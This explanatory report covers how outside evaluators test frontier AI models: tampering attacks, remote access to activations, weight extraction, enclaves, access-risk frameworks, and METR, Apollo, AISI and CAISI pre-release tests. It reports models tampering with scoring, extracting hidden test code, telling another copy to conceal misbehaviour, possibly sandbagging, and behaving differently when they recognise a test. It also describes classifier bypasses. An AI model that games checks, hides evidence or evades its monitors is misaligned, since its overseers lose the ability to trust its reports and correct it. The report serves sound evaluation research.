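Tampering with an open-weight model directly tests the danger, since anyone who downloads the model can do the same. But Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported red-teaming before the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include tampering. Users of a closed model can normally only send prompts, so a tampering test is useful only if it provides evidence about how the model would respond to prompts that nobody has tried yet.

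On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. On 60 models, fine-tuning also matched or beat a private prompt attack that the UK AI Security Institute supplied and most of the researchers could not see. Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve, but not a guaranteed upper limit, since the private attack recovered more on the other five models.

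But a test that reported 70% for every unlearned model would have been just as cautious, and it wouldn't have helped anyone tell a robust model from a fragile one. Milder forms of tampering, such as pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, provide better evidence because they recovered more knowledge from the models that were also more vulnerable to prompts. When the researchers used four other attacks to predict each model's worst result under prompt attack, the correlation between predicted and actual results rose modestly, from 0.77 with prompt attacks alone to 0.83 with tampering included.

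The researchers repeated the experiment with jailbreaks on nine other models. Fine-tuning again tended to beat prompts, but nine models were too few to show a clear correlation between the two. All the models in both experiments came from the same small Llama model, and many of the 65 were successive versions of one another, so they provide less independent evidence than 65 unrelated models would.

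### Why open models are an imperfect substitute

A closed model may be larger than any open one, and its developer may have suppressed dangerous knowledge differently. The method of suppression strongly affects what an attack recovers, as the table shows. Testers can use open models to develop a technique and find out when it fails, but results on Llama don't measure how much the technique would recover from Claude or GPT.

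Most research on model internals has not even used the best open models. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, examined 184 papers on the internals of language models. Among those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Better models were available, and the researchers suspect that cost and engineering were part of the reason they went unused. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. A laboratory would need at least eleven 80-gigabyte graphics processors just to load them.

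Some tampering is already possible on closed models. Several companies have let customers fine-tune models by uploading examples through an API, while the weights stay on the companies' servers. Che and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to jailbreak OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Reading activations remotely requires a more elaborate system than a fine-tuning API.

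### Sending the experiment to the model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a public service led by Northeastern University, lets researchers study the internals of large open models without receiving the weights. It loads the models onto shared computers, and researchers send their experiments to it. Its software library, NNsight, is an example of structured access, in which a host keeps the weights and lets outsiders perform a defined set of operations on the model. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, call the strongest version "de facto white-box" access, meaning that a tester can run any process on the model without copying it.

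One example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues changes three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The researcher prompts the model with "The truth is the" and writes one line of code to set neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 in a middle layer to 10. Another line marks the model's output to be saved. The change inverts the meaning of the output, so that the model produces, for example, "lie" instead of "truth".

NNsight first records a researcher's code as a graph instead of running it on their computer. The graph lists the code's operations, with arrows showing which result feeds into which operation. Some arrows take a value out of the model and others put a changed value back in. A change can't depend on a value the model calculates later, so a researcher can't use the output of layer 20 to alter layer 10 in the same run.

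NNsight sends the graph to NDIF as a text file. The server runs the model, carries out the extra operations at the right points and returns the values the researcher marked. The changes apply only to that request, so many people can experiment on one copy of a model without affecting each other. Garçon, a similar internal tool built by Anthropic, runs whatever code a researcher writes. That makes sharing unsafe, so each user needs a separate copy of the model.

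Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed a standard experiment on models with up to 66 billion parameters. On a conventional research cluster, loading time grew almost in proportion to model size. NDIF had already loaded the models, so there was almost no wait. Communicating with the server added a roughly constant delay, but NDIF was still faster overall for models with 3 billion parameters or more. The team also ran a pilot with Llama 3.1 405B but published no timings for a model that large.

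NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B and the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss among the models now available. Since gpt-oss also shows its raw chain of thought, a tester can compare that text with the model's activations. The service is free for researchers, although NDIF's *The Fabric* says that the publicly funded computers are for people with a US affiliation or collaborator. American taxpayers bear much of the cost. The US National Science Foundation announced a $9 million grant for the project. The grant covers research as well as the service, so it does not show what one experiment costs.

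### What the host would have to hold back

NDIF does not offer closed models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think companies could adopt its design without giving up their weights, and encourage them to do so. But the design they describe lets the researcher choose which values to get back, and has no list of values that the host refuses to return. This hardly matters when anyone can download the model, but a company that keeps its weights secret would need such a list.

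The reason is simple algebra. In many parts of a model, a layer multiplies its input x by a table of weights W to get its output y:

y = Wx

Suppose W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns. A researcher who saves the input and output for 4,000 tokens can arrange them as the columns of two square tables, X and Y. Then Y = WX, and if X has an inverse (no token's input is just a mixture of the others), the researcher can solve for the weights:

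W = YX⁻¹

One long prompt could reveal the whole table, apart from rounding errors, even though the researcher never asked for a weight and every saved value was an ordinary activation.

A host could defend itself by returning less data. That prompt yields 32 million numbers if the researcher receives every input and output of the layer, but only one if the server does the analysis and returns, say, a lie detector's score. The host can also limit the total amount of data, and Tlaie and Farrell recommend restricting how fast it leaves the system. At one gigabyte a day, a thief would need more than two years to copy the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B. But the 32 million numbers that reveal one 4,000-by-4,000 table, at two bytes each, would take only about an hour and a half. A speed limit therefore protects the model as a whole better than it protects the details of one layer.

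### Secure enclaves and remote attestation

Structured access protects the developer, but the evaluator still has to trust the developer's server. The developer could read the test questions and train the next model on them, or run the test on a safer model than the one it sells. A secure enclave is meant to protect both sides. It is an area of a computer's hardware that runs a program in isolation, so that even the person who administers the machine can't see inside. A test in an enclave would go roughly as follows:

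1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that runs the test, and both inspect its code.
2. The enclave loads the program, and the chip calculates a fingerprint of it. Changing a single character of the code would change the fingerprint.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key built into the hardware. Both sides check the signature from their own offices, which is called remote attestation.
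4. The developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the questions, each encrypted so that only this enclave can read them.
5. The program runs the test and releases only the results that both sides agreed to.

The program can also fingerprint the weights so the evaluator can later check that the developer released the same model. Attestation proves only which program ran, not whether it is harmless. If the two sides agree to release every activation, the algebra above works just as well on results from an enclave. Both sides must also trust the chip's manufacturer, and a very capable attacker might learn secrets from the chip's power use or timing.

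Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising way to keep weights and test data private, but wrote in 2025 that it was unknown whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. This is a serious gap because every model in this debate is at least that large. They also cited OpenMined, which develops privacy software, as evidence that technical solutions exist. But they gave no results from its work with evaluators, and the fact that a tool exists is little evidence of how fast or expensive it would be in a real audit.

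### Matching risks to kinds of access

Developers' fear of theft has some basis. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. The leak is an argument against handing over weights, but a much weaker one against letting researchers examine a model that stays on the company's servers.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, tried to separate these cases. They wrote it for RUSI, a British defence think tank, after three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all. Their Access–Risk Matrix has a row for each kind of access and a column for each risk. A "high" rating means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. The table lists the risks they rate as high and some of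 the safeguards they propose.

| What the evaluator can reach | Risks rated high | Proposed safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Jailbreaks | Time limits on testing; agreed rules for disclosing flaws |
| Internals, to read | Theft of the model; accidental exposure | Secure enclaves; systems that block exports; logs of each session |
| Internals, to change | Manipulation of the model; jailbreaks; use in real attacks; access that outlasts the test | Fine-tuning in a sandbox; vetting of evaluators; logins that expire automatically |
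| System prompts and settings | None | |
| Training data | Rebuilding the model's capabilities; accidental exposure | Separate compartments for data; access only for those who need it |
| Test data and results | Accidental exposure | Security training; secure handling |
| Tools connected to the model | Access that outlasts the test | Automatic expiry; regular checks on who has access |
| Computing hardware | Stolen logins; access that outlasts the test | Hardware security keys; automatic expiry |

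In the matrix, black-box access is sometimes rated riskier than white-box access. Ordinary queries have a high risk rating for jailbreaks, while reading the internals has only a medium one. Queries also have a medium rating for theft, because a rival can train its own model on the answers. The ability to change a model has the worst ratings overall.

Hurel and colleagues describe the ratings as indicative and say that some of the threats are hypothetical. Many of their real examples did not involve evaluators. Google, whose models outsiders want to test, supported the project, although the conclusions are the researchers' own.

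The matrix also puts reading activations and reading weights in the same row. That row has a high rating for theft mainly because an evaluator could copy the weights directly. Someone who could see only selected activations would have to reconstruct the weights, and a host can make that much harder by limiting what it returns. A company that used this row to reject all internal access would be refusing access to activations because of a risk that comes mainly from access to weights.

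The list of safeguards also has no entry for manipulation of the model, even though the matrix rates that risk as high when evaluators can change the internals. NDIF already addresses part of this problem, since a researcher's changes disappear after each request and never reach other users. A developer could similarly let evaluators fine-tune a separate copy of the model and delete it after the test.

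### Which safeguards have been shown to work

Tlaie and Farrell sort threats by how capable an attacker must be and how much the harm depends on intent. At one extreme, an evaluator accidentally posts an API key on a public page, and anyone who finds it can use the model. At the other, a government breaks into the evaluator's computers to steal the weights. Between them are criminals who trick an evaluator into revealing a password.

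Companies in many industries already guard against mistakes and ordinary crime with hardware security keys, narrow permissions, activity logs and logins that expire. These safeguards cover several of the risks in the matrix and require no new AI research. They take staff time, but they are no reason to delay giving evaluators more access.

Defences against the most capable attackers are less certain. Homomorphic encryption would let a computer run calculations on encrypted weights without decrypting them, but Tlaie and Farrell say it is far from ready for modern language models. Zero-knowledge proofs would let a developer prove that a model passed a test without revealing the model, but nobody yet knows how well they work on full-size models. Differential privacy adds random noise to results so that they reveal little about any one training record. This protects the people in the data but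 not necessarily the model's design, and too much noise would spoil the test.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities with strict internal partitions and one-way data links to protect models from the most advanced state attackers. RAND says companies could build them today with proven technology. These facilities would help prevent theft from outside, but a developer would still have to decide which results an evaluator could take away.

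The choice of which outputs evaluators may receive affects the quality of the test as well as its security. If an evaluator wants to run a known lie detector on a thousand answers, a server that returns a thousand scores is enough. Open-ended investigation is harder to fit into a list of approved outputs. In the 2025 auditing game, for example, nobody could have named in advance the feature that led the best team to the crucial documents. One compromise is to let evaluators look at almost anything during a supervised session but take away only results that someone has checked. This requires reviewers who understand the work, and a slow review would use up an evaluator's limited time. Tlaie and Farrell would rather have evaluators work on the developer's premises, but they turned to remote methods because they expect governments to resist inspections by foreigners.

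## Pre-release tests by METR and Apollo Research, 2024 to 2026

METR, a research nonprofit, tests closed models before release to measure how much work they can do without human help. It usually tests them through an API, often for only a week or two. It is mainly concerned about models that could greatly speed up AI research or keep themselves running outside human control. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive their developers or users.

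METR has used similar methods to test a series of OpenAI models, and OpenAI has gradually given METR more access. The models also changed, so these tests can't isolate the effect of access, but they show what METR could and could not conclude under each set of terms.

### How METR measures a model

METR gives an agent software tasks of different lengths and records which ones it completes. The length of a task is the time a skilled person needs for it, and most of these times come from contractors who did the tasks. METR then fits a curve to the results and finds the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. If H is that horizon, the predicted chance of success on a task of length t is

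P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In November 2025, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. These figures imply that β is about 0.8, so the model would complete just under 30% of eight-hour tasks.

METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon was wide, from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, largely because a different selection of tasks could have given a different estimate. The estimate also depends on the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. When METR tried OpenAI's own Codex scaffold on a slightly different set of tasks, the estimate fell below an hour.

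### Five tests and their terms

OpenAI describes each model's tests and safeguards in a system card. The cards for o1-preview and o3 leave out some of METR's terms, and METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol does not give the length of the test.

| Model | Time allowed | Versions supplied | Raw chain of thought | Company information | Review before publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 6 days, or 14 counting an early version | An early version, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
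| o3 (April 2025) | 15 days according to OpenAI; three weeks according to METR | Earlier checkpoints | Apparently not | Some internal test results and help with interpreting METR's own | Not stated |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Three weeks | Early checkpoints and the launch candidate | Yes | Answers to an "assurance checklist" | OpenAI; METR removed some details |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | Two weeks | Two checkpoints | Yes, for part of the testing | Checklist answers, benchmark scores and confidential information for a forecast | OpenAI's communications and legal teams |
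| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | Not stated | The final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, evidently without the usual safeguards | Yes | Questionnaire answers, benchmark scores, reports of internal incidents and a guide to Codex | OpenAI's communications and legal teams |

OpenAI (2024) reports in its system card that o1-preview did worse than existing public models when METR tested it with a simple scaffold. After METR adapted the scaffold slightly, the model performed about as well as the best of them, so testing with only the first scaffold would have understated its abilities. METR thought that many of the remaining failures were fixable too, and it had too little time with the model to put a confident upper limit on what it could do.

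When METR tested o3, it could not tell from the outputs what the model was trying to do. According to OpenAI's summary of METR's report, o3 cheated in about 1% of all attempts. On a task that asked it to make a calculation run faster on a graphics chip, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, for example by changing the timer to record an implausibly short time. METR could catch this because the tampering was visible in the code. It saw no sign that o3 was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), but sandbagging may leave no sign in a model's outputs.

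METR had access to GPT-5's reasoning, which an AI system reviewed. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that this review helped METR determine that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to the checklist made METR more confident that neither the measured capabilities nor the results of this review were misleading.

The version of a model that a company supplies can also determine the result. In OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reports that the version with safeguards refused every prompt in its agent tests, while the helpful-only version did substantially better on them than experienced people.

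### What two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max allowed

METR's dated log of its next test shows how little of an evaluator's time may be usable. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI said that the second checkpoint was final, but on 12 November it said that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR collected nearly all its published results after that notice. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report for review on 14 November, two days after the notice.

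OpenAI also provided versions that showed the raw chain of thought, but without "zero data retention", under which the company does not store a tester's prompts and the model's answers. An evaluator using such a version has to weigh the value of seeing the reasoning against the risk of exposing its test questions. METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning and found no sign of sandbagging. Its automated monitor flagged seven runs, all false alarms.

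Finding no sandbagging in the 81 transcripts is only partly reassuring. Even if they were a fair sample, the model could have sandbagged in almost 4% of runs. The monitor had caught only 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test, so it could have missed some cases. The model's reasoning also contained odd language that a reader could easily misinterpret, such as a worry about "code illusions". METR also thought the model would find it relatively easy to recognise METR's tasks as tests.

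METR had to rely on OpenAI's word for some questions. OpenAI stated that it had not suppressed relevant capabilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them. They still have some value because they commit OpenAI to specific claims that later evidence could contradict, but they are much weaker evidence than a tester could get by inspecting the training records.

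### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

By June 2026, METR had access to raw reasoning, the final checkpoint and the railfree version. In its tests, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had evaluated with its standard scaffold. In some tasks, the model submitted intermediate answers containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

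METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The choice of rule changed the answer by a factor of more than 20. It had mattered much less for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which cheated in 14 of 385 runs on METR's two main sets of tasks. Counting those runs as successes would have raised its time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to about 3 hours 48 minutes.

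When a model cheats on a task, the attempt does not show whether it could have completed the task honestly. METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which may underrate a capable model that found an easier route. Counting them as successes credits the model with a skill it has not shown. Excluding them works only if the model is equally likely to cheat on tasks it could solve and tasks it could not. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, excluding those attempts removes its hardest tasks and makes it look more capable than it is.

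Suppose an agent makes 20 attempts at 16-hour tasks, succeeding honestly in 4, failing in 6 and cheating in 10. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the cheating attempts are left out and 70% if cheating counts as success. With β kept at 0.8, the corresponding horizons are about 3, 10 and 46 hours. The agent's behaviour is the same in all three cases, and reading its reasoning would not settle which figure is right.

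Extra access therefore helps a tester recognise cheating but does not show how the model would have performed in an honest attempt. The problem lies partly in the test environment, which deeper access to the model cannot fix. To measure honest performance, METR would have to close the loopholes in its tasks and run them again, perhaps with clearer instructions, since it believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

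Long tasks are also scarce, so a few attempts can have a large effect on the estimate. Excluding attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the most informative tasks. METR considered 270 hours far beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably, and did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

METR instead based its conclusions on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models, would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. These judgements are reasonable, but they depend partly on figures from the model's developer.

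OpenAI also told METR about incidents during internal use, including some in which the model tried to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such open misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more worrying tendencies. The argument is weak if those tendencies are harder to see. METR recognises this, and says it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks a traditional pre-release test cannot rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

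### Apollo Research and models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is an even bigger problem for Apollo Research, because Apollo tests whether a model will deceive people as well as whether it can. A model that cannot solve a hard programming problem will fail whether or not it knows it is being tested, but a model that would deceive a real user may behave honestly when it suspects a test.

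Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, according to a report quoted in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Anthropic described the arrangement as "fairly short notice". According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, Apollo examined strategic deception, scheming and evaluation awareness, among other things. A model that behaves well in such a test may be honest, or it may have recognised the test.

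To separate the explanations, a tester can make the scenarios more realistic or remove clues that they are artificial, then see whether the model's behaviour changes. Each new scenario takes time to build and check, so this is hard to do in a few days. Apollo received two checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before Anthropic launched it in February 2026. Apollo expected that the necessary experiments would take significant time, so it decided not to give a formal assessment.

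Short tests are common. miclchen lists seven days for METR's test of GPT-4.5, about a week for METR's test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and eight days for SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5. An AI model did the research for the list and miclchen spot-checked it. The list includes only tests with published dates, so it may not be representative. In a Future of Life Institute survey, Google DeepMind reported giving an external evaluator three to five weeks, and xAI reported more than five weeks. None of the METR tests with known lengths reached the 20 business days that European guidance considers appropriate for most evaluations.

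Even a test that finishes before public release may come late. The Future of Life Institute reports that outside evaluators finished testing GPT-5 after OpenAI had deployed it widely inside the company. This matters for the risks METR studies because a model used only internally could still speed up AI research or interfere with its developer's work.

### The case for reading activations

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators should now assume evaluation awareness affects every black-box test. Part of its evidence comes from an experiment with OpenAI's o3. When researchers removed remarks about being tested from the model's chain of thought, it took covert actions in 24.2% of cases, up from 13.2%. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers altered the remarks directly, this is good evidence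 that the thought of being tested made o3 take fewer covert actions.

But this experiment required control over the raw chain of thought, not access to activations. The argument for access to activations is that models can recognise a test without saying so in their reasoning. Anthropic looked for this in Claude Mythos Preview, using classifiers trained on activations and a tool that turns activations into words. It found unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. At these rates, a person reading the reasoning in 1,000 transcripts would find 8 cases and miss the other 65. With a newer tool of the same kind, Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness 16% of the time.

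Apollo also expects activations to be harder to disguise through training than written reasoning. It therefore wants evaluators to have access to activations by default when there is reason to suspect evaluation awareness or sandbagging, along with raw reasoning, fine-tuning and model versions with fewer safeguards. Apollo argues that if a company can suppress a model's internal signals that it is being tested, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. Anthropic suppressed such signals in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and saw some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. Apollo carries out such evaluations and would benefit from better access, but the experiments it cites do not depend on its opinion of that access.

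### Are activations readable enough?

The main objection is that a tester may not be able to interpret the activations. In o1's 2024 system card, OpenAI called them "large blocks of illegible numbers" that had yielded only simple concepts. It considered a chain of thought far more legible, but acknowledged that researchers did not know whether it accurately reflected the model's thinking. Tools for interpreting activations have improved since then. But in a 2026 experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, three such tools failed to improve predictions about ordinary model behaviour, which suggests that the objection still applies.

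A detector's errors can also make the share of transcripts it flags differ from the true rate of evaluation awareness. Suppose a tool flags 16% of transcripts and catches 80% of the cases in which a model has recognised a test. If it wrongly flags 2% of the other transcripts, the true rate is (16 − 2)/(80 − 2), or about 18%. If it wrongly flags 10%, the true rate is (16 − 10)/(80 − 10), or about 9%. If it wrongly flags 16%, the result is compatible with no evaluation awareness.

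To measure the tool's false alarm rate, testers need transcripts in which they know the model did not suspect a test. They cannot identify these by reading them, because the tool is meant to find suspicions the model has not written down. Conversations with real users would provide a partial check, but a model may suspect a test there too, and outside evaluators seldom have access to such conversations.

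Changing activations gives stronger evidence, as it did in the omelette case, but the change might also damage the model. In AuditBench, models altered to be more honest admitted to faults they did not have. An evaluator could guard against this by also making an unrelated change of the same size and comparing the results.

Apollo argues convincingly that evaluators need to try these methods. Outsiders can't test them without access, so a company can't reasonably refuse access on the grounds that the methods are unproven. There is much weaker evidence that a reading of activations can prove a model is safe or deceptive.

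### Who decides what the public learns

Evaluators usually sign a non-disclosure agreement before they test an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company reviews and approves outside evaluators' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. OpenAI offers to pay all of these evaluators regardless of their results, though some decline. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it free access to their models.

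OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts. One excerpt treats as confidential the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released to the public by the planned publication date, along with any work based on that model. The evaluator needs OpenAI's written approval to publish. OpenAI may therefore keep control of findings from deeper access, such as a problem in a helpful-only version or an early checkpoint that it never releases. Outsiders can look for problems in the released version themselves. Another excerpt ends most confidentiality duties two years after disclosure, but not for trade secrets.

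The known effects of these reviews on METR's reports are small. After the review of its GPT-5 report, METR removed details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. METR's Lucas Sato wrote that these removals didn't affect the report's conclusions or tone. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and would not approve or reject conclusions about safety. METR did not change its conclusions because of that review.

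But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat its evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". METR still thinks these arrangements are worthwhile, because confidentiality lets companies share technical details they would otherwise withhold, and because both sides can try new kinds of evaluation without the burden of a formal oversight relationship.

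According to the Future of Life Institute, evaluators of Anthropic's and xAI's models could publish after a company review that might remove material. The Chinese developer Z.ai said that its evaluators could publish without approval once the model was public. OpenAI allowed this only for tests that evaluators ran independently on the released model. An evaluator could therefore avoid needing approval by waiting for the release, but would lose the chance to warn the company before release and any access that ordinary customers lack.

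## Government testers, cyber ranges and models with safeguards switched off

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test many of the same models as METR and Apollo Research. Developers have given them detailed access to their models' safeguards and have switched some of those safeguards off for them. Many of AISI's best-known results therefore describe a version of a model that the public cannot use. AISI also builds its own testbeds, including simulated company networks for AI agents to attack.

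### What the two institutes receive

CAISI's access dates from August 2024, when, as the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements to receive new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after their public release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). The American and British institutes ran their first joint tests later that year. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how early consultations grew into an ongoing, voluntary partnership with access at several stages of a model's development.

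Anthropic gave both institutes versions of its models that ranged from completely unprotected to fully protected. It also shared documents on the design and known weaknesses of its safeguards, along with the scores its classifiers assign to messages. Testers can use these scores much as they use log-probabilities, to see which blocked message came closest to getting through. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published the same day, lists what AISI received for tests of safeguards against biological misuse, including helpful-only models, prototypes of unreleased safeguards, internal policy documents and the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also turned off selected protections during the tests, including the system that bans accounts.

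Neither company mentions activations, gradients or training data. The institutes seem to have had good black-box access to the models and much deeper access to the filters around them. Private testers sometimes get part of this access. METR, for example, received GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning and a version of the model without the usual safeguards.

### What the institutes found

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, shows how extra time can change what testers find. CAISI had early access, which helped it understand the system's architecture, and later attacked the released version. It found two security flaws but at first thought other protections made them impossible to exploit. After more analysis, it combined them with an attack that hijacked the AI agent. The combination worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control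 the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

AISI's work on biological misuse ran from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. AISI attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. The work produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Testing the model alone would have missed some of the flaws, because they were in how OpenAI had configured its products. These flaws let harmful material pass without triggering moderation.

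Government testers got past one of Anthropic's early classifiers by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material. Anthropic then patched this vulnerability. Another attack disguised harmful conversations by encoding them. Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards, because a patch for that attack alone would not have stopped similar ones.

A flaw that AISI finds under these conditions may be much harder for criminals to find, because they can't read the monitor's reasoning and OpenAI can ban them. If each attempt to get past a filter has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, but one who is banned after ten has a chance of just under 10%, unless they open another account. By the end of the 2025 work, AISI thought that anyone developing a general attack on OpenAI's full system would set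 off so many warnings that monitoring would probably catch them.

### How a cyber range works

AISI first tested hacking ability with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find a weakness in a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute moved on to larger environments because these challenges were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models, and rarely represented the monitoring that a real attacker would face.

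A cyber range is a simulated network of computers and services. In AISI's earlier ranges, experts planted weaknesses that form a chain, so the tester can count how many steps an agent completes. "The Last Ones" has 32 steps and, according to The Decoder, simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. To complete it, the agent must explore the network, steal login details, move from machine to machine and take data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

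In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to finish The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Most of that lead came from the three finished attempts, since the other seven averaged about 18 steps.

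Because the steps come in order, an agent that gets stuck at step 12 scores 12, even if it could easily have done the next 20. Mythos Preview had a similar problem on "Cooling Tower", a range about attacks on industrial equipment. It failed to finish because it got stuck in the part with ordinary office systems, so the result was little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

The score also depends on how many tokens the agent may use. AISI allowed up to 100 million per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. AISI sets a limit of 2.5 million on its smaller challenges because the best models would otherwise succeed too often for AISI to estimate their time horizons.

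### How much ten attempts can show

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The success rate had doubled, but with so few attempts luck could explain much of the change. A Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true success rate. If a model succeeds in a share p of n attempts, the 95% interval is

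(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 3 successes in 10, the top of the fraction is 0.492 ± 0.343 and the bottom is 1.384, so the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, it runs from about 31% to 83%.

The two intervals overlap a good deal, although overlap alone doesn't rule out a real difference. If the checkpoints were equally capable and the nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, the newer checkpoint would get six or more of them about 18% of the time, so the results on this range alone are weak evidence of improvement. The newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which makes the case stronger. A test would need about 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have a good chance of telling a 30% success rate from a 60% one.

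The two checkpoints also confused people outside AISI. Some argued that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI notes that this was nearly true of the earlier version, an internal checkpoint. The version Anthropic gave to selected outside organisations was much stronger.

### A network with no planted route

AISI recognised in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. It spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research, with encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and software on each machine that looks for attacks. The agent has to recover a scrambled form of an administrator's password. AISI did not deliberately build in a route to it. The UK's National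 Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, covers tests of three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the newer range, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The lower ends of the 95% Wilson intervals for their success rates are 76% and 74%. Their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time, although The Decoder had reported that it had the best result on the older range, The Last Ones.

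Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. At that median, forty attempts would cost about $6,700, which is cheap for a government test. Time may have been a tighter limit than money, since AISI tested the pre-release version over four days in November.

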